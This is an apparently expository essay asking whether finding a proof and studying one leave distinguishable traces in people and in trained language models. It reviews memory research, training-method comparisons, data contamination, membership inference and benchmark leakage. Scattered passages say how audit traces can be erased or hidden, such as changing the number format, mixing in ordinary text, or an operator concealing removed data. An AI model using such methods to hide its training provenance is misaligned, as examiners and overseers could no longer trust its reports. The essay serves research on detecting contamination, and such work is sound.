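If this reasoning rules out every test of Ada's past, it may seem to rule out all knowledge of the past. The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out in *The Analysis of Mind* that we can suppose, without contradiction, that the world began five minutes ago with people who seem to remember a past that never happened. Events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now or later could disprove this hypothesis.

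The argument about Ada and Ben also applies to the whole world. Every observation anyone could make, including a look at Ada's notebook, is a final-state test of the world. A world with a long history and a world five minutes old could be in the same state, so no observation can infallibly tell them apart. If the argument showed that examiners have no evidence about how Ada got her proof, it would also show that geologists have no evidence about the ice ages.

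This is a good reason to reject the claim that final-state tests give no evidence of origin, which the three-state example has already refuted. Such tests are still fallible, but all evidence about the past is fallible in the way Russell describes, and an examiner who cannot rule out every conceivable history of Ada is no worse off than a geologist. Russell called his hypothesis "logically tenable, but uninteresting" and took it for granted that we know about the past. He used it to show that remembering happens entirely in the present, which is close to the second premise. He also remarked that a man who can recite a poem need not remember any occasion on which he read it, and Ada may likewise know the proof but have forgotten finding it.

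Russell's hypothesis also does not affect the claim about learners who aim for the deriver's state, because that claim is about incentives, and nobody stands to gain from making a five-minute-old world look older.

Russell's sceptic proposes that the world began five minutes ago, just as a long history would have left it. This hypothesis fits every observation as well as the long history does, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and people dismiss it because they find it wildly improbable to begin with. The likelihood ratio is also 1 for an agent that studied the proof and ended in exactly Ada's state, but Ada's examiner cannot dismiss this history so easily, because people read proofs every day and operators routinely copy what a model has written.

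However, she can look for evidence elsewhere. Russell's hypothesis covers every notebook, library record and memory, but when Ben comes to match Ada, only Ben changes, so the library still has a record of the book he borrowed.

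## Do deriving and studying leave different traces in people?

Ada's examiner would not need the library's records if working out a proof usually left people in a different state from studying it. The three-state example assumed this, with invented probabilities. Psychologists have looked for real differences since the 1970s, mostly by testing memory. They have found modest ones, which may disappear among people who have mastered what they studied.

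### Answers people produce and answers they read

People tend to remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named this the *generation effect* in 1978. In their experiments, people either read a pair of words such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" and the letter *f* and had to supply the synonym. They later remembered more of the words they had supplied. Ada's examiner needs this comparison between generated and presented answers.

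Sharon Bertsch and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis combined 445 such comparisons from 86 studies. On average, generating gave an advantage of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). This means the average person who generated the words remembers more words than about 66% of the people who read them.

It isn't settled why this happens. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* (Kizilirmak, Galvao Gomes da Silva and colleagues, 2015) reviews the main explanations. Extra effort seems not to be the reason, because Bertsch and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the task's difficulty. A better explanation is that producing a word makes people think about its meaning and connect it with things they already know. The effect vanishes with made-up words, which have no meaning to think about. But if that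 is what helps, Ben may have had the same help, because he studied the proof until he could explain it to a child, while people in these experiments only glance at a word once.

The meta-analysis also found a larger effect after longer delays. If everybody remembers nearly everything straight after learning, their scores will barely differ, and a difference may appear only once people start to forget. This is consistent with the fact that a person's state can only lose information about the past over time. That loss limits what the best possible test can detect, but an ordinary memory test can fall short of that limit at first and come closer to it later.

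Kizilirmak and colleagues' own experiment was closer to solving a problem. They showed 20 adults 159 photographs reduced to pure black and white, so that a dog, for example, looked like scattered blotches. The participants had 20 seconds to work out what each picture showed. If they ran out of time, they saw a greyscale version for three seconds and named the object. They worked out 60% of the pictures themselves. A week later the participants, who did not expect a memory test, saw the pictures again among 53 new ones, with ten seconds for each.

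Participants identified 78% of the pictures they had solved the first time and 41% of those whose solutions they had only seen. They also recognised 71% of the solved pictures as familiar, against 57% of the others.

Suppose an examiner picks one of the old pictures and thinks it equally likely that a participant solved it or saw the solution. If the participant can identify it now, the likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.41, or about 1.9, and the probability that he solved it the first time rises from 50% to 66%. If he only recognises the picture, the ratio is about 1.25.

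Generating may have contributed little even to these figures. People solve the pictures they find easy, and they will probably solve the same ones a week later whether or not they remember them. The participants identified 45% of the new pictures. Suppose that memory did not help, and that each person could identify the same 45 pictures out of every 100 whenever they had ten seconds. All 45 would be among the 60 that the person solved in the first session, which allowed more time. The person would then identify 75% of the solved pictures (45 out of 60) and none of the others. Without any effect of generating, the gap would be twice as large as the real one.

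Kizilirmak and colleagues checked whether people had learned only from the easy pictures. Having seen a picture before raised the success rate by 16 percentage points for the harder half of the pictures and by 13 for the easier half, so people learned from both. But this comparison combines solved and shown pictures, so it does not measure how much the solving contributed.

Experimenters who use word pairs avoid the problem by making the task so easy that almost everyone produces the right word. They can then choose at random which words people generate and which they read. So the cleanest evidence for the generation effect comes from the tasks that are least like finding a proof.

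There is another reason to expect less difference between Ada and Ben. In the picture experiment, people saw a solution only after trying to find it. Slamecka and Fevreiski had found that people who try to produce an answer and fail remember it better, once they are told it, than people who just read it. So Ben could get part of Ada's advantage by spending ten minutes on the problem before he opens the book.

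### Flashes of insight

Ada may remember the moment when she saw that each border takes the next odd number. Psychologists call such sudden understanding *insight*, and the feeling that comes with it the "aha!" experience. If people had that feeling only when they solved a problem themselves, remembering it would be good evidence that they had derived the solution.

But people who read a solution can feel an "aha!" too. The participants in the picture experiment reported one for 47% of the solutions they found and 59% of the solutions they were shown, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The feeling went with slightly better memory for both kinds of solution. Ben may well have said "aha!" when he turned the page and saw the square.

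Several experiments on insight and memory don't compare deriving with reading. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (Becker, Sommer and Cabeza, 2025), 31 people identified objects in the same kind of black-and-white picture while in a brain scanner. After each solution, they rated how sudden it was, how certain they were, and how good it felt, and the researchers added the ratings to measure insight. Five days later, the researchers tested whether participants recognised the picture, remembered solving it, and could name the object.

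Among correctly solved pictures, the odds of remembering one were 2.1 times as high if the solution had come with high insight as with low insight. For example, if someone has a 50% chance of remembering a low-insight solution, this would make it about 68% for a high-insight one. Part of the reason could be that high-insight solutions came faster, but the association remained when Becker and colleagues allowed for solution time. Both groups of pictures were ones that people had solved themselves, so the result distinguishes one kind of deriver from another. (Nor does a feeling of insight guarantee a correct solution. About 40% of the wrong answers came with high insight.)

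The brain scans showed that when insight was stronger, the pattern of activity in two areas of the visual cortex changed more between seeing the picture and solving it. The amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory, were also more active. The change in the visual cortex and the activity in the hippocampus were both associated with better memory five days later.

The scanner was running while people solved the pictures, so its data record the solving, as a film of Ada moving her counters would. To find a physical trace that a final-state test could use, someone would have to scan people days later and compare those who had solved a picture with those who had seen the answer. Becker and colleagues did not make that comparison.

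Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Neural Mechanisms of the Effect of Spontaneous Insight on Re-Solution*, also compared solutions people found themselves with and without an "aha!". Twenty-five students solved Chinese word puzzles and tried them again a day later. They succeeded on 86.9% of the puzzles they had first solved with an "aha!" and 82.4% of those solved without one.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels*, studied the insight people get from being shown an answer. They gave 35 students riddles with proposed solutions. One riddle reads "sixty days", and its solution is a character made of two copies of the character for "month". The students remembered solutions better when they suddenly understood them than when they could not see the connection. They usually could not see it because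 the experimenters had paired the riddle with the wrong solution. The experimenters supplied all the solutions, so a vivid and lasting memory of understanding something is not evidence that a person worked it out.

### Children who reached the same skill by different routes

Remembering words and pictures is quite different from mastering a method. Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, asked whether it matters how children master one. They studied 112 American children aged about eight to ten. The method the children were meant to learn was to change only one thing at a time in an experiment. For example, to find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll further, a child should use the same ball, surface and length of run on both ramps. If the balls also differ, either the slope or the ball could explain the result.

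All the children first set up four experiments with ramps and balls. Eight children did this perfectly, so they already knew the method. Klahr and Nigam had randomly assigned the children to two groups. In one, an experimenter set up good and bad experiments, asked the children whether each would let them "tell for sure", and explained why or why not. In the other, children kept designing experiments without examples, explanations or feedback.

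Then every child designed four more experiments. Klahr and Nigam counted a child as a master if at least three were sound. Eight children already knew the method. Among the rest, 40 of the 52 who were taught it became masters, compared with only 12 of the 52 who were left to discover it. An examiner who took mastery as a sign of discovery would have been wrong about 40 of the 52 children who became masters.

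A week later, another experimenter, who didn't know which group each child had been in, asked the children to criticise two flawed posters from a science fair. One poster was about whether boys or girls have better memories, and the other was about whether holes in a ping-pong ball affect how far it flies. The score was the number of valid criticisms:

| How the child had learned | Children | Average score | Average without comments about the method itself |
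|---|---|---|---|
| Already knew the method | 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Discovered it | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Learned it from the teacher | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Tried to discover it but did not master it | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Had the lesson but did not master it | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

The masters did clearly better than the rest, but Klahr and Nigam found no statistically significant difference between masters who had discovered the method and masters who had learned it from a teacher. They conclude that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. This is the closest experiment to the case of Ada and Ben, since it compares people who mastered the same thing in different ways.

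This is weaker evidence of a match than it may seem, because with only 12 discoverers the averages are uncertain. The standard errors that Klahr and Nigam report imply a 95% range for the difference in the main score from about 1.8 points in favour of the taught masters to about 4.4 in favour of the discoverers. The upper end is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the last column, which leaves out the comments about the method itself, the discoverers lead by 1.8 points, or about half a standard deviation. That is slightly larger than the average generation effect, but with so few children it could be chance.

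The two sets of masters may also have differed from the start. Klahr and Nigam chose at random which children to teach, but they could not choose which children mastered the method. Only about a quarter of the children left alone discovered it, and these may have been unusually able or interested in science. The taught masters probably included many children who would never have discovered it themselves. A fair comparison would include only the taught children who would have discovered the method if left alone, but nobody knows who they were. So even if the discoverers were better at judging posters, discovering the method might not be the reason.

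This matters a great deal to teachers, who want to know what causes what, but less to the examiner. If clever children are more likely to discover things, cleverness is a trace of discovery. But it shows only what sort of child usually discovers the method, so an examiner who relies on it will wrongly credit any clever child who learned the method in a lesson.

Criticising posters is also a useful skill that a good lesson can teach, so being good at it is probably weak evidence of how a child learned it. Nobody asked the children what they had tried with the ramps before they found the method, and their answers might have separated the two groups much better.

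Deanna Kuhn and David Dean objected that a week is too short. Dean and Kuhn (2005) pointed out that Klahr and Nigam had not reported whether the children went on using the method, and that people may behave differently after the lesson, when nobody is telling them what to do. In *Direct instruction vs. discovery* (2007), they followed three groups of 15 children of about the same age. One group spent 12 sessions over 10 weeks on problems that needed the method. Another did the same after an initial lesson, and the third had only the lesson. They concluded that the lesson was neither necessary nor sufficient for children to learn the method well and keep it.

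In an earlier experiment by Chen and Klahr, children who had been taught still did better than a control group seven months later, on a test quite different from the lesson. Strand-Cary and Klahr later followed 72 pupils for up to three years after the teaching, and in 2008 they again argued that the route to mastery made little difference.

The two sides partly address different questions. Dean and Kuhn compared ways of getting children to master the method, while Klahr's claim about learning paths concerns children who have already mastered it. In the 2007 study, the children who had only the lesson also had far less practice than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding the method oneself. Perhaps a person who derives something usually gets more practice. If that is the only lasting difference, Ben can remove it by practising.

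### From an average to a verdict on one person

Even if a better experiment proved that derivers score higher on average than studiers on some test, that difference might help the examiner very little in deciding about Ada.

Let each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and let the averages be *d* standard deviations apart. If derivers and studiers are equally common, the best rule is to pass everyone who scores above the midpoint between the averages. This rule is right with probability

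$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. A deriver's score falls on the correct side of the midpoint unless it is more than *d*/2 below the derivers' average, and the same goes for studiers in the other direction. The last column below gives the result for an examiner who has promised to credit at most 5% of studiers, and so has to set a higher pass mark:

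| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Correct verdicts with the best cut-off | Derivers credited when 5% of studiers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the average generation effect) | 58% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 13% |
| 1 | 69% | 26% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% |
| 3.3 | 95% | 95% |

A difference of half a standard deviation is large enough to matter to a school, which can improve the results of thousands of pupils a little. But an examiner who relies on it to judge individuals gets four verdicts in every ten wrong, when a coin would get five wrong. If she keeps her 5% promise, she turns away about seven derivers out of eight.

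She could combine several tests. If their results were independent, averaging *k* of them would multiply the gap by √*k*, so 44 tests with a gap of 0.5 each would get her to 95%. But the results all come from the same person, and someone with a good memory does well on every memory test. Suppose that within each group any two tests have a correlation of 0.25, which is fairly low. Then the combined gap never exceeds

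$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25}} = 1$$

however many tests she adds, and her accuracy never exceeds 69%. To do better she needs a different kind of evidence, one on which derivers and studiers differ much more.

Most of the experiments above also measure memory over a whole list of words or pictures. Ada has only one proof, so her examiner can't count how many items she remembers and compare the total with an average.

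### Asking people where an idea came from

The examiner can get a different kind of evidence by asking Ada, since people usually know whether they worked something out or read it.

*Source Monitoring*, a 1993 review by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, explains how people make such judgements. On their account, a memory does not usually come with a label giving its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. Memories of things we saw or heard tend to contain more detail about sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of our own thoughts tend to contain more about the mental work that produced them, such as searching, comparing and giving up. So Ada may remember fiddling with the counters and conclude that the proof is hers, while Ben may remember the diagram on a left-hand page and conclude that the proof is not his. People usually make these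 inferences quickly and without noticing, but they can also reason about them deliberately ("I can't have thought of that, I was never any good at geometry").

Such an inference can be wrong in either direction. Johnson and her colleagues found that when people mistake a new item for an old one, they tend to attribute it to somebody else. They seem to assume that they would remember it better if they had come up with it themselves, which is reasonable given the generation effect. Similarly, if Ada has forgotten the afternoon with the counters and the proof seems only vaguely familiar, she may conclude that she read it somewhere.

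The opposite mistake is *unconscious plagiarism*, in which someone sincerely believes that another person's idea is their own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced it experimentally in 1989. People sat in groups of four and took turns naming things in a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Afterwards each person tried to recall their own items, and then to think of new ones. Although they were told to avoid other people's items, about 3% to 9% of their answers, depending on the task, were items that someone else had given.

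These error rates are low enough to make self-report look much better than any of the memory tests. In a group of four, three-quarters of the items come from other people, so the odds that a randomly chosen item is a person's own are 1 to 3. Even if 9% of the items people claimed as their own came from others, the odds that a claimed item was theirs were about 10 to 1. A claim therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 30, compared with 1.9 for solving a picture again. If honest people were as reliable about proofs, asking Ada whether she worked it out would give better evidence than a long examination.

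Some evidence suggests that people remember their own solutions for at least a few days. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, participants had solved and later recognised 36.0% of the pictures, and had solved and later remembered solving 32.7%, after an allowance for guessing. So when they recognised a picture they had solved, they remembered solving it about nine times out of ten. But the researchers didn't supply any solutions, so the experiment can't show how often people would have claimed supplied solutions as their own.

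Brown and Murphy's participants answered within the same session, had nothing to gain from a false claim, and had little reason to think about other people's items after hearing them. Ben, by contrast, has spent hours with the proof. Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect tested what happens when people work on an idea that isn't theirs. Participants suggested unusual uses for everyday objects in groups, and later pictured some of the ideas and thought of ways to improve others. When they tried a week later to recall their own suggestions, they were more likely to claim someone else's idea if they had thought of ways to improve it. Picturing an idea did not have the same effect.

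Source monitoring offers an explanation. Improving an idea takes mental work, and a memory of that work resembles a memory of having the idea. When Ben adapts the counters to even numbers and then to cubes, he forms accurate memories of his own reasoning, but he did that reasoning after reading the book. Years later, a student who worked through a proof this thoroughly may be more likely to believe he found it himself than one who studied it less carefully.

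The former Beatle George Harrison lost a copyright case in 1976 over "My Sweet Lord". The judge found that Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Harrison could describe how he had written the song, and the judge did not accuse him of lying about it. The judge relied on the similarity of the two tunes and Harrison's knowledge of the earlier one.

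## Do deriving and studying leave different traces in trained models?

Researchers can compare deriving and studying more cleanly in models than in people. Klahr and Nigam could not have the same child both discover a method and learn it from a teacher, but an experimenter can copy a model, train one copy on written solutions, and reward the other for finding its own. Apart from chance, any difference between the finished copies then comes from how they were trained.

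### How good is the analogy?

When a model has already learned from general text, developers call further training on written solutions *supervised fine-tuning*. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as imitating experts. The match is only rough between supervised fine-tuning and Ben's studying, and between reinforcement learning and Ada's deriving.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of particular words in a particular order. Ben did more than that: he studied the proof until he could explain it to a child. Reward training can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares versions of the same models that began with different chances of giving the target answers. Qwen2-7B gave them 3.5% of the time before any reward and learned them slowly but successfully.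 A separately fine-tuned version, which hardly ever gave them at the start, never improved much.

Reward makes such answers more frequent whether the model worked them out or read them in its early training, so a reward-trained model isn't necessarily like Ada.

### What the model forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much of its other abilities a model loses when it learns a task from written solutions with how much it loses when it learns from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer mathematics questions, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and they taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of copies with different settings, then tested the language models on unrelated abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

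Under reward training, the old abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. Copies trained on solutions reached similar skill only by losing some of their old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.5, "2" with probability 0.1 and, wrongly, "7" with probability 0.4. Reward training removes the 7 and leaves the correct answers in their old proportion, so "4" rises to 5/6 and "2" to 1/6. If the network instead trains on labels that always say "2", it ends up answering "2" every time. Both networks are now always right, but the second has changed much more. One measure of the change is the *KL divergence*:

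$$D = \sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The divergence is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, after reward training and ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, after training on the labels. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward training ends at whichever fully correct behaviour has the smallest divergence. In the digit experiment, this measure accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and a version that averages over the old network's answers accounted for 96%. (The second version accounted for 71% in the language models.) The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%.

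This explanation is a problem for an examiner because forgetting would depend on how unusual the training text is for the model, not on who found the solution. Labels that were "4" five times in six and "2" one time in six would have had the same effect as the reward. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than the rewarded network. They also trained a model on answers written by a reward-trained model, and the two models had the same balance of learning and forgetting. If Ben learned from Ada's notebook, he would be indistinguishable from her by this measure.

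Two other papers help explain why studying ordinary solutions does damage. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a very simple classifier to show that a model can forget even when every solution it studies is correct, because it also fits the solutions' style, which disturbs its earlier judgements. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Fine-tuning taught the task faster than reward training but disrupted more of the components behind the model's earlier abilities.

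The difference may also depend heavily on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use tools and compared two settings. The one with smaller steps and smaller batches scored only 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on the old abilities. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions and found a setting that matched reward training on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings, on a smaller model, so the disagreement isn't settled.

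Joshi and colleagues also tested a method that falls between studying and deriving. The model writes its own answer and is trained to match the next-word probabilities of a second copy, which can see a written solution. This is like Ben attempting the proof in his own words while someone with the book open corrects him. The method preserved old abilities over a wider range of settings than ordinary fine-tuning did, even though it still relied on a written solution. An examiner therefore can't conclude that a model derived anything just because it has forgotten very little.

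### Which weights change

The two kinds of training also seem to change the weights differently. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared publicly released models with the models they started from, and counted the weights that had stayed the same:

| Starting model | Unchanged after training on solutions | Unchanged after training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% | 79.9% |
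| Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% | 68.3% |

Across all the reward-trained models examined, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. The two 8B models in the table were trained on different data, but both 14B models come from the same project and were trained on mathematics. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also gives low figures, 12% and 22%, for two other fine-tuned models.

Much of this large gap comes from rounding. Many developers store weights in the bfloat16 format, in which the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504. If a training step would raise a weight from 0.5 to 0.501, the stored number stays at 0.5. Reward training makes many changes this small, so many weights appear unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* reports that most of this apparent stability disappeared with a larger step size. Shenfeld and colleagues found none when they trained in a 32-bit format, which did not affect performance. A developer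 could therefore erase this trace by choosing a different number format.

The location of the changes may be harder to disguise. Reward training changed many of the same weights in five models that had the same starting point but different training data. In one part of the network, the average overlap between two models was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Reward training also tended not to change the directions in which a layer acts most strongly, while fine-tuning did change them. *Sparsity Curse* adds that fine-tuned models tend to move in shared directions and reward-trained models in more varied ones.

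The examiner needs the weights from before the training to see any of this, because she can't tell from the finished model alone which weights moved. The earlier weights are a record of an earlier state, so a test that uses them is not strictly a final-state test, though they are easy to get for a model built on a public one. The comparisons also cover whole training runs with thousands of problems, so they don't show which problems the model worked out and which it had read about.

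### What else a finished model reveals

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can reveal what it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on narrow topics such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts, averages the difference in their activations over the first few words, and finds which words that difference corresponds to. For a model trained on financial advice, these included "stocks" and terms related to "investment", even though the texts had nothing to do with finance.

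An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times as well. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a related method that compares the weights directly and also doesn't require the training data. But the traces in activations mostly disappeared when developers mixed ordinary text into the training. These traces also reveal the topic of the training, which would be the same for an Ada and a Ben.

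Tests can also show whether two models share an origin. You can reorder a network's hidden units without changing what it does, so two networks that started from separate random weights have no reason to have similar units in the same positions. A fine-tuned copy usually has units similar to the original's in the same positions. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test with a known false-alarm rate. They tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 models, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In later work, Rohith Kuditipudi and others used the order of the training data. Models tend to remember text better if it appeared late in their training. If a developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model should not predict the later ones better than the earlier ones.

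These tests are good at detecting when someone has built on another developer's weights, but less useful for detecting when a model has learned from another model's answers. The independence test is designed to count two models as independent if they had separate random starts, even if one trained on the other's output.

Such training sometimes leaves a trace. One of the 33 narrowly trained models had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers written by a teacher model with that preference. Comparing it with the same model before this training turned up the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though the lists never mention cats. This works because the teacher had an unusual trait to pass on. If the teacher contributed only a correct proof, there may be nothing as distinctive to find.

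### How traces fade

Later training can erase the effect of reading a solution on a model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven public tests into the training data of small language models, repeating some of them 144 times. They measured training in units of about 20 words or word parts per weight, a common rule of thumb for how much text to train a model on. A model with 124 million weights was trained on the questions during the second unit. One unit later, it still did better on them than on similar questions it had never seen. After five units of new text, it no longer did better even on the questions repeated 144 times.

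They also inserted each question four times into the training of OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on those tests rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but it lost 87% of that gain during the next 13% of its remaining training.

Part of the reason is *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The direct contribution of an early step shrinks along with the weights. If $\gamma_i$ is the size of step *i* and λ is the decay setting, the fraction left at step $t_2$ of a contribution made at step $t_1$ is

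$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

For example, if each step removes 0.003% of what remains of an early step's direct effect, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues use calculations like this to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. An early step can still matter indirectly, because it affects where later steps start.

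*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds forgetting. However, the questions seen 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after five units of later training. The paper suggests that those questions may have been easier to begin with.

Forgetting also has limits. When Bordt and colleagues kept reusing the same text instead of supplying new text, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions that appeared at intervals throughout training had the strongest effect. Ada's theorem is in thousands of books and web pages, so a model is unlikely to forget it. A model is much more likely to forget a solution mentioned in passing in one old paper, which is also the kind of solution that people checking an Erdős problem are most likely to miss.

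A faded trace may also come back. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the training of four small models on 25 billion words and word parts, with five copies of some mathematics and programming test questions near the beginning. They trained other copies without the questions. By the end, the two groups scored about the same. Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned some copies and reward-trained others, using only clean data. In almost every case the models that had seen the questions pulled ahead again, by between 2 and about 4 percentage points. (Their error bars leave out the variation between training runs, so gaps this small could partly be chance.)

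Fine-tuning brought back the contaminated models' advantage only on the questions they had seen. After reward training, they also did somewhat better on altered versions of the mathematics questions and on a separate programming test. This fits the 2025 argument by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. But some of the broad skill here came from leaked answers, which is a problem for an examiner who takes broad skill as a sign of deriving.

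### How membership inference works

To find out whether a model saw a particular solution, the usual method is membership inference. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Take the text, for example the proof as Ben's book words it, and record the probability that the model gives to each successive word.
2. Average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The result is the model's loss on the text, and it is low if the model finds the text easy to predict.
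3. Work out how low the loss would probably be if the model had never seen the text.
4. If the actual loss is much lower than that, conclude that the text was in the training data.

Suppose the loss is 0.9, and only one in a hundred models trained without the book has a loss that low. The test's *false positive rate*, the probability that it flags a model that wasn't trained on the book, is then about 1%. More refined versions also use models trained *with* the book, and calculate the likelihood ratio between the two groups.

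Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, object to the third step. Researchers can train a hundred small models without a text, but nobody outside a large AI company knows exactly what its models were trained on, and retraining even one of them is too expensive. Without models known not to have been trained on the text, the false positive rate is unknown.

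Testers have tried to get around this by measuring the same model's loss on other texts that it can't have seen, such as articles published after its training. But the tester needs to know how loss on this particular text varies between models, and this method measures how one model's loss varies between texts. If half of all models trained without Ben's book could easily predict its wording, the true false positive rate would be 50%, but trials on other texts might put it at zero. Recent articles also mention recent events, which may make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to membership.

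Other testers compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues reply that publication affects other texts too. If people quote the proof in online forums, a model can learn its wording there without training on the book. This could lead to a false accusation in a copyright case, but it matters less for origination, since a model that learned the proof from a forum still took it from a source. However, the examiner now needs models that never saw *any* version of the proof, and these would be very hard to train when the theorem is more than two thousand years old.

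Reward training makes membership inference even harder, since it rewards right answers and doesn't directly raise the probability of a given text. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) included some competition and logic problems in a model's reward training and kept similar ones out. Methods based on the model's loss were close to chance at telling the two sets apart. Tao and colleagues did better with a method that has the model solve a problem, shows it its own solution and asks for a different one. The method then compares how uncertain the model was at each word of the two solutions, because a model that has earned rewards on a problem tends to follow the same reasoning even when asked for a different solution.

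The method's average AUC was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, the method would be right about 64% and 60% of the time. A positive result would show only that the model had practised on the problem, and the model might have been recalling a solution each time it earned a reward.

### Sounder ways to show exposure

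Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid the difficulty. One is to plant a random item in a text before publishing it. A publisher could print a random nine-digit number beside Ben's proof and later measure how easily a model predicts it, compared with all the other numbers that the publisher might have drawn. If *N* numbers were possible and the publisher accuses a model only when the real one is among the *k* easiest to predict, then

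$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{N}$$

For example, if the real number ranks first out of a billion possible numbers, the probability of this happening by chance is at most one in a billion. The publisher doesn't need to know what else was in the training data, because a model that wasn't trained on the number could rank it first only by chance.

A watermark spreads the randomness through the text. Suppose the publisher finds 20 places in the proof where two wordings are equally good, and chooses between them by coin toss. A model that never saw the published text would prefer its wording in about half of those places, and the chance that it would do so in all 20 is less than one in a million. Both methods require someone to prepare the text before publication, so they can't be used for a solution already in print.

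The third method is to get the model to write out a long passage that isn't in its input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they answered. After one problem from HumanEval, a programming test, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems with their official solutions and reproduced the misspelling "examble". It produced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of a science test this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9% of HumanEval and none of the science test.

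A match is convincing only if the text would be hard to produce without having seen it. All four models wrote out between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but the paper does not count this as a sign of leakage because WinoGrande's sentences come in nearly identical pairs, and a model that sees one of a pair can often construct the other. Short proofs raise the same difficulty, since two people who independently think of the square of counters may write almost the same three lines. A shared misspelling would be better evidence of copying than the shared mathematics.

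### When the examiner finds nothing

Finding a strong trace of a solution can show that a model saw it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it did not. Suppose an examiner can extract a proof from one in ten models that read it, but from only one in a million that did not. If she succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of exposure is 100,000. Extraction fails on nine in ten models that read the proof, so if she starts from even odds, a failure lowers the probability that the model read it only from 50% to about 47%.

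The models in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment would have misled her in the same way before their final training. An operator may also hide the evidence on purpose. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, criticise testing machine unlearning by checking whether membership inference fails. They argue that a model's internal representation of unlearned items can differ from that of items it never saw, even when the test classifies both as unseen. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, point out that a company with both the old and the new model can compare their probabilities to see what it removed. An outsider who can only query the new model may find no sign of the removal.

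Even clear evidence of exposure doesn't show that an answer depended on that exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests drops from about 85 to 69, and its HumanEval score drops from 100 to less than 4. This is a sensible way to deny credit for anything the model could have recited, but the model may still be able to solve more than 4% of the problems.

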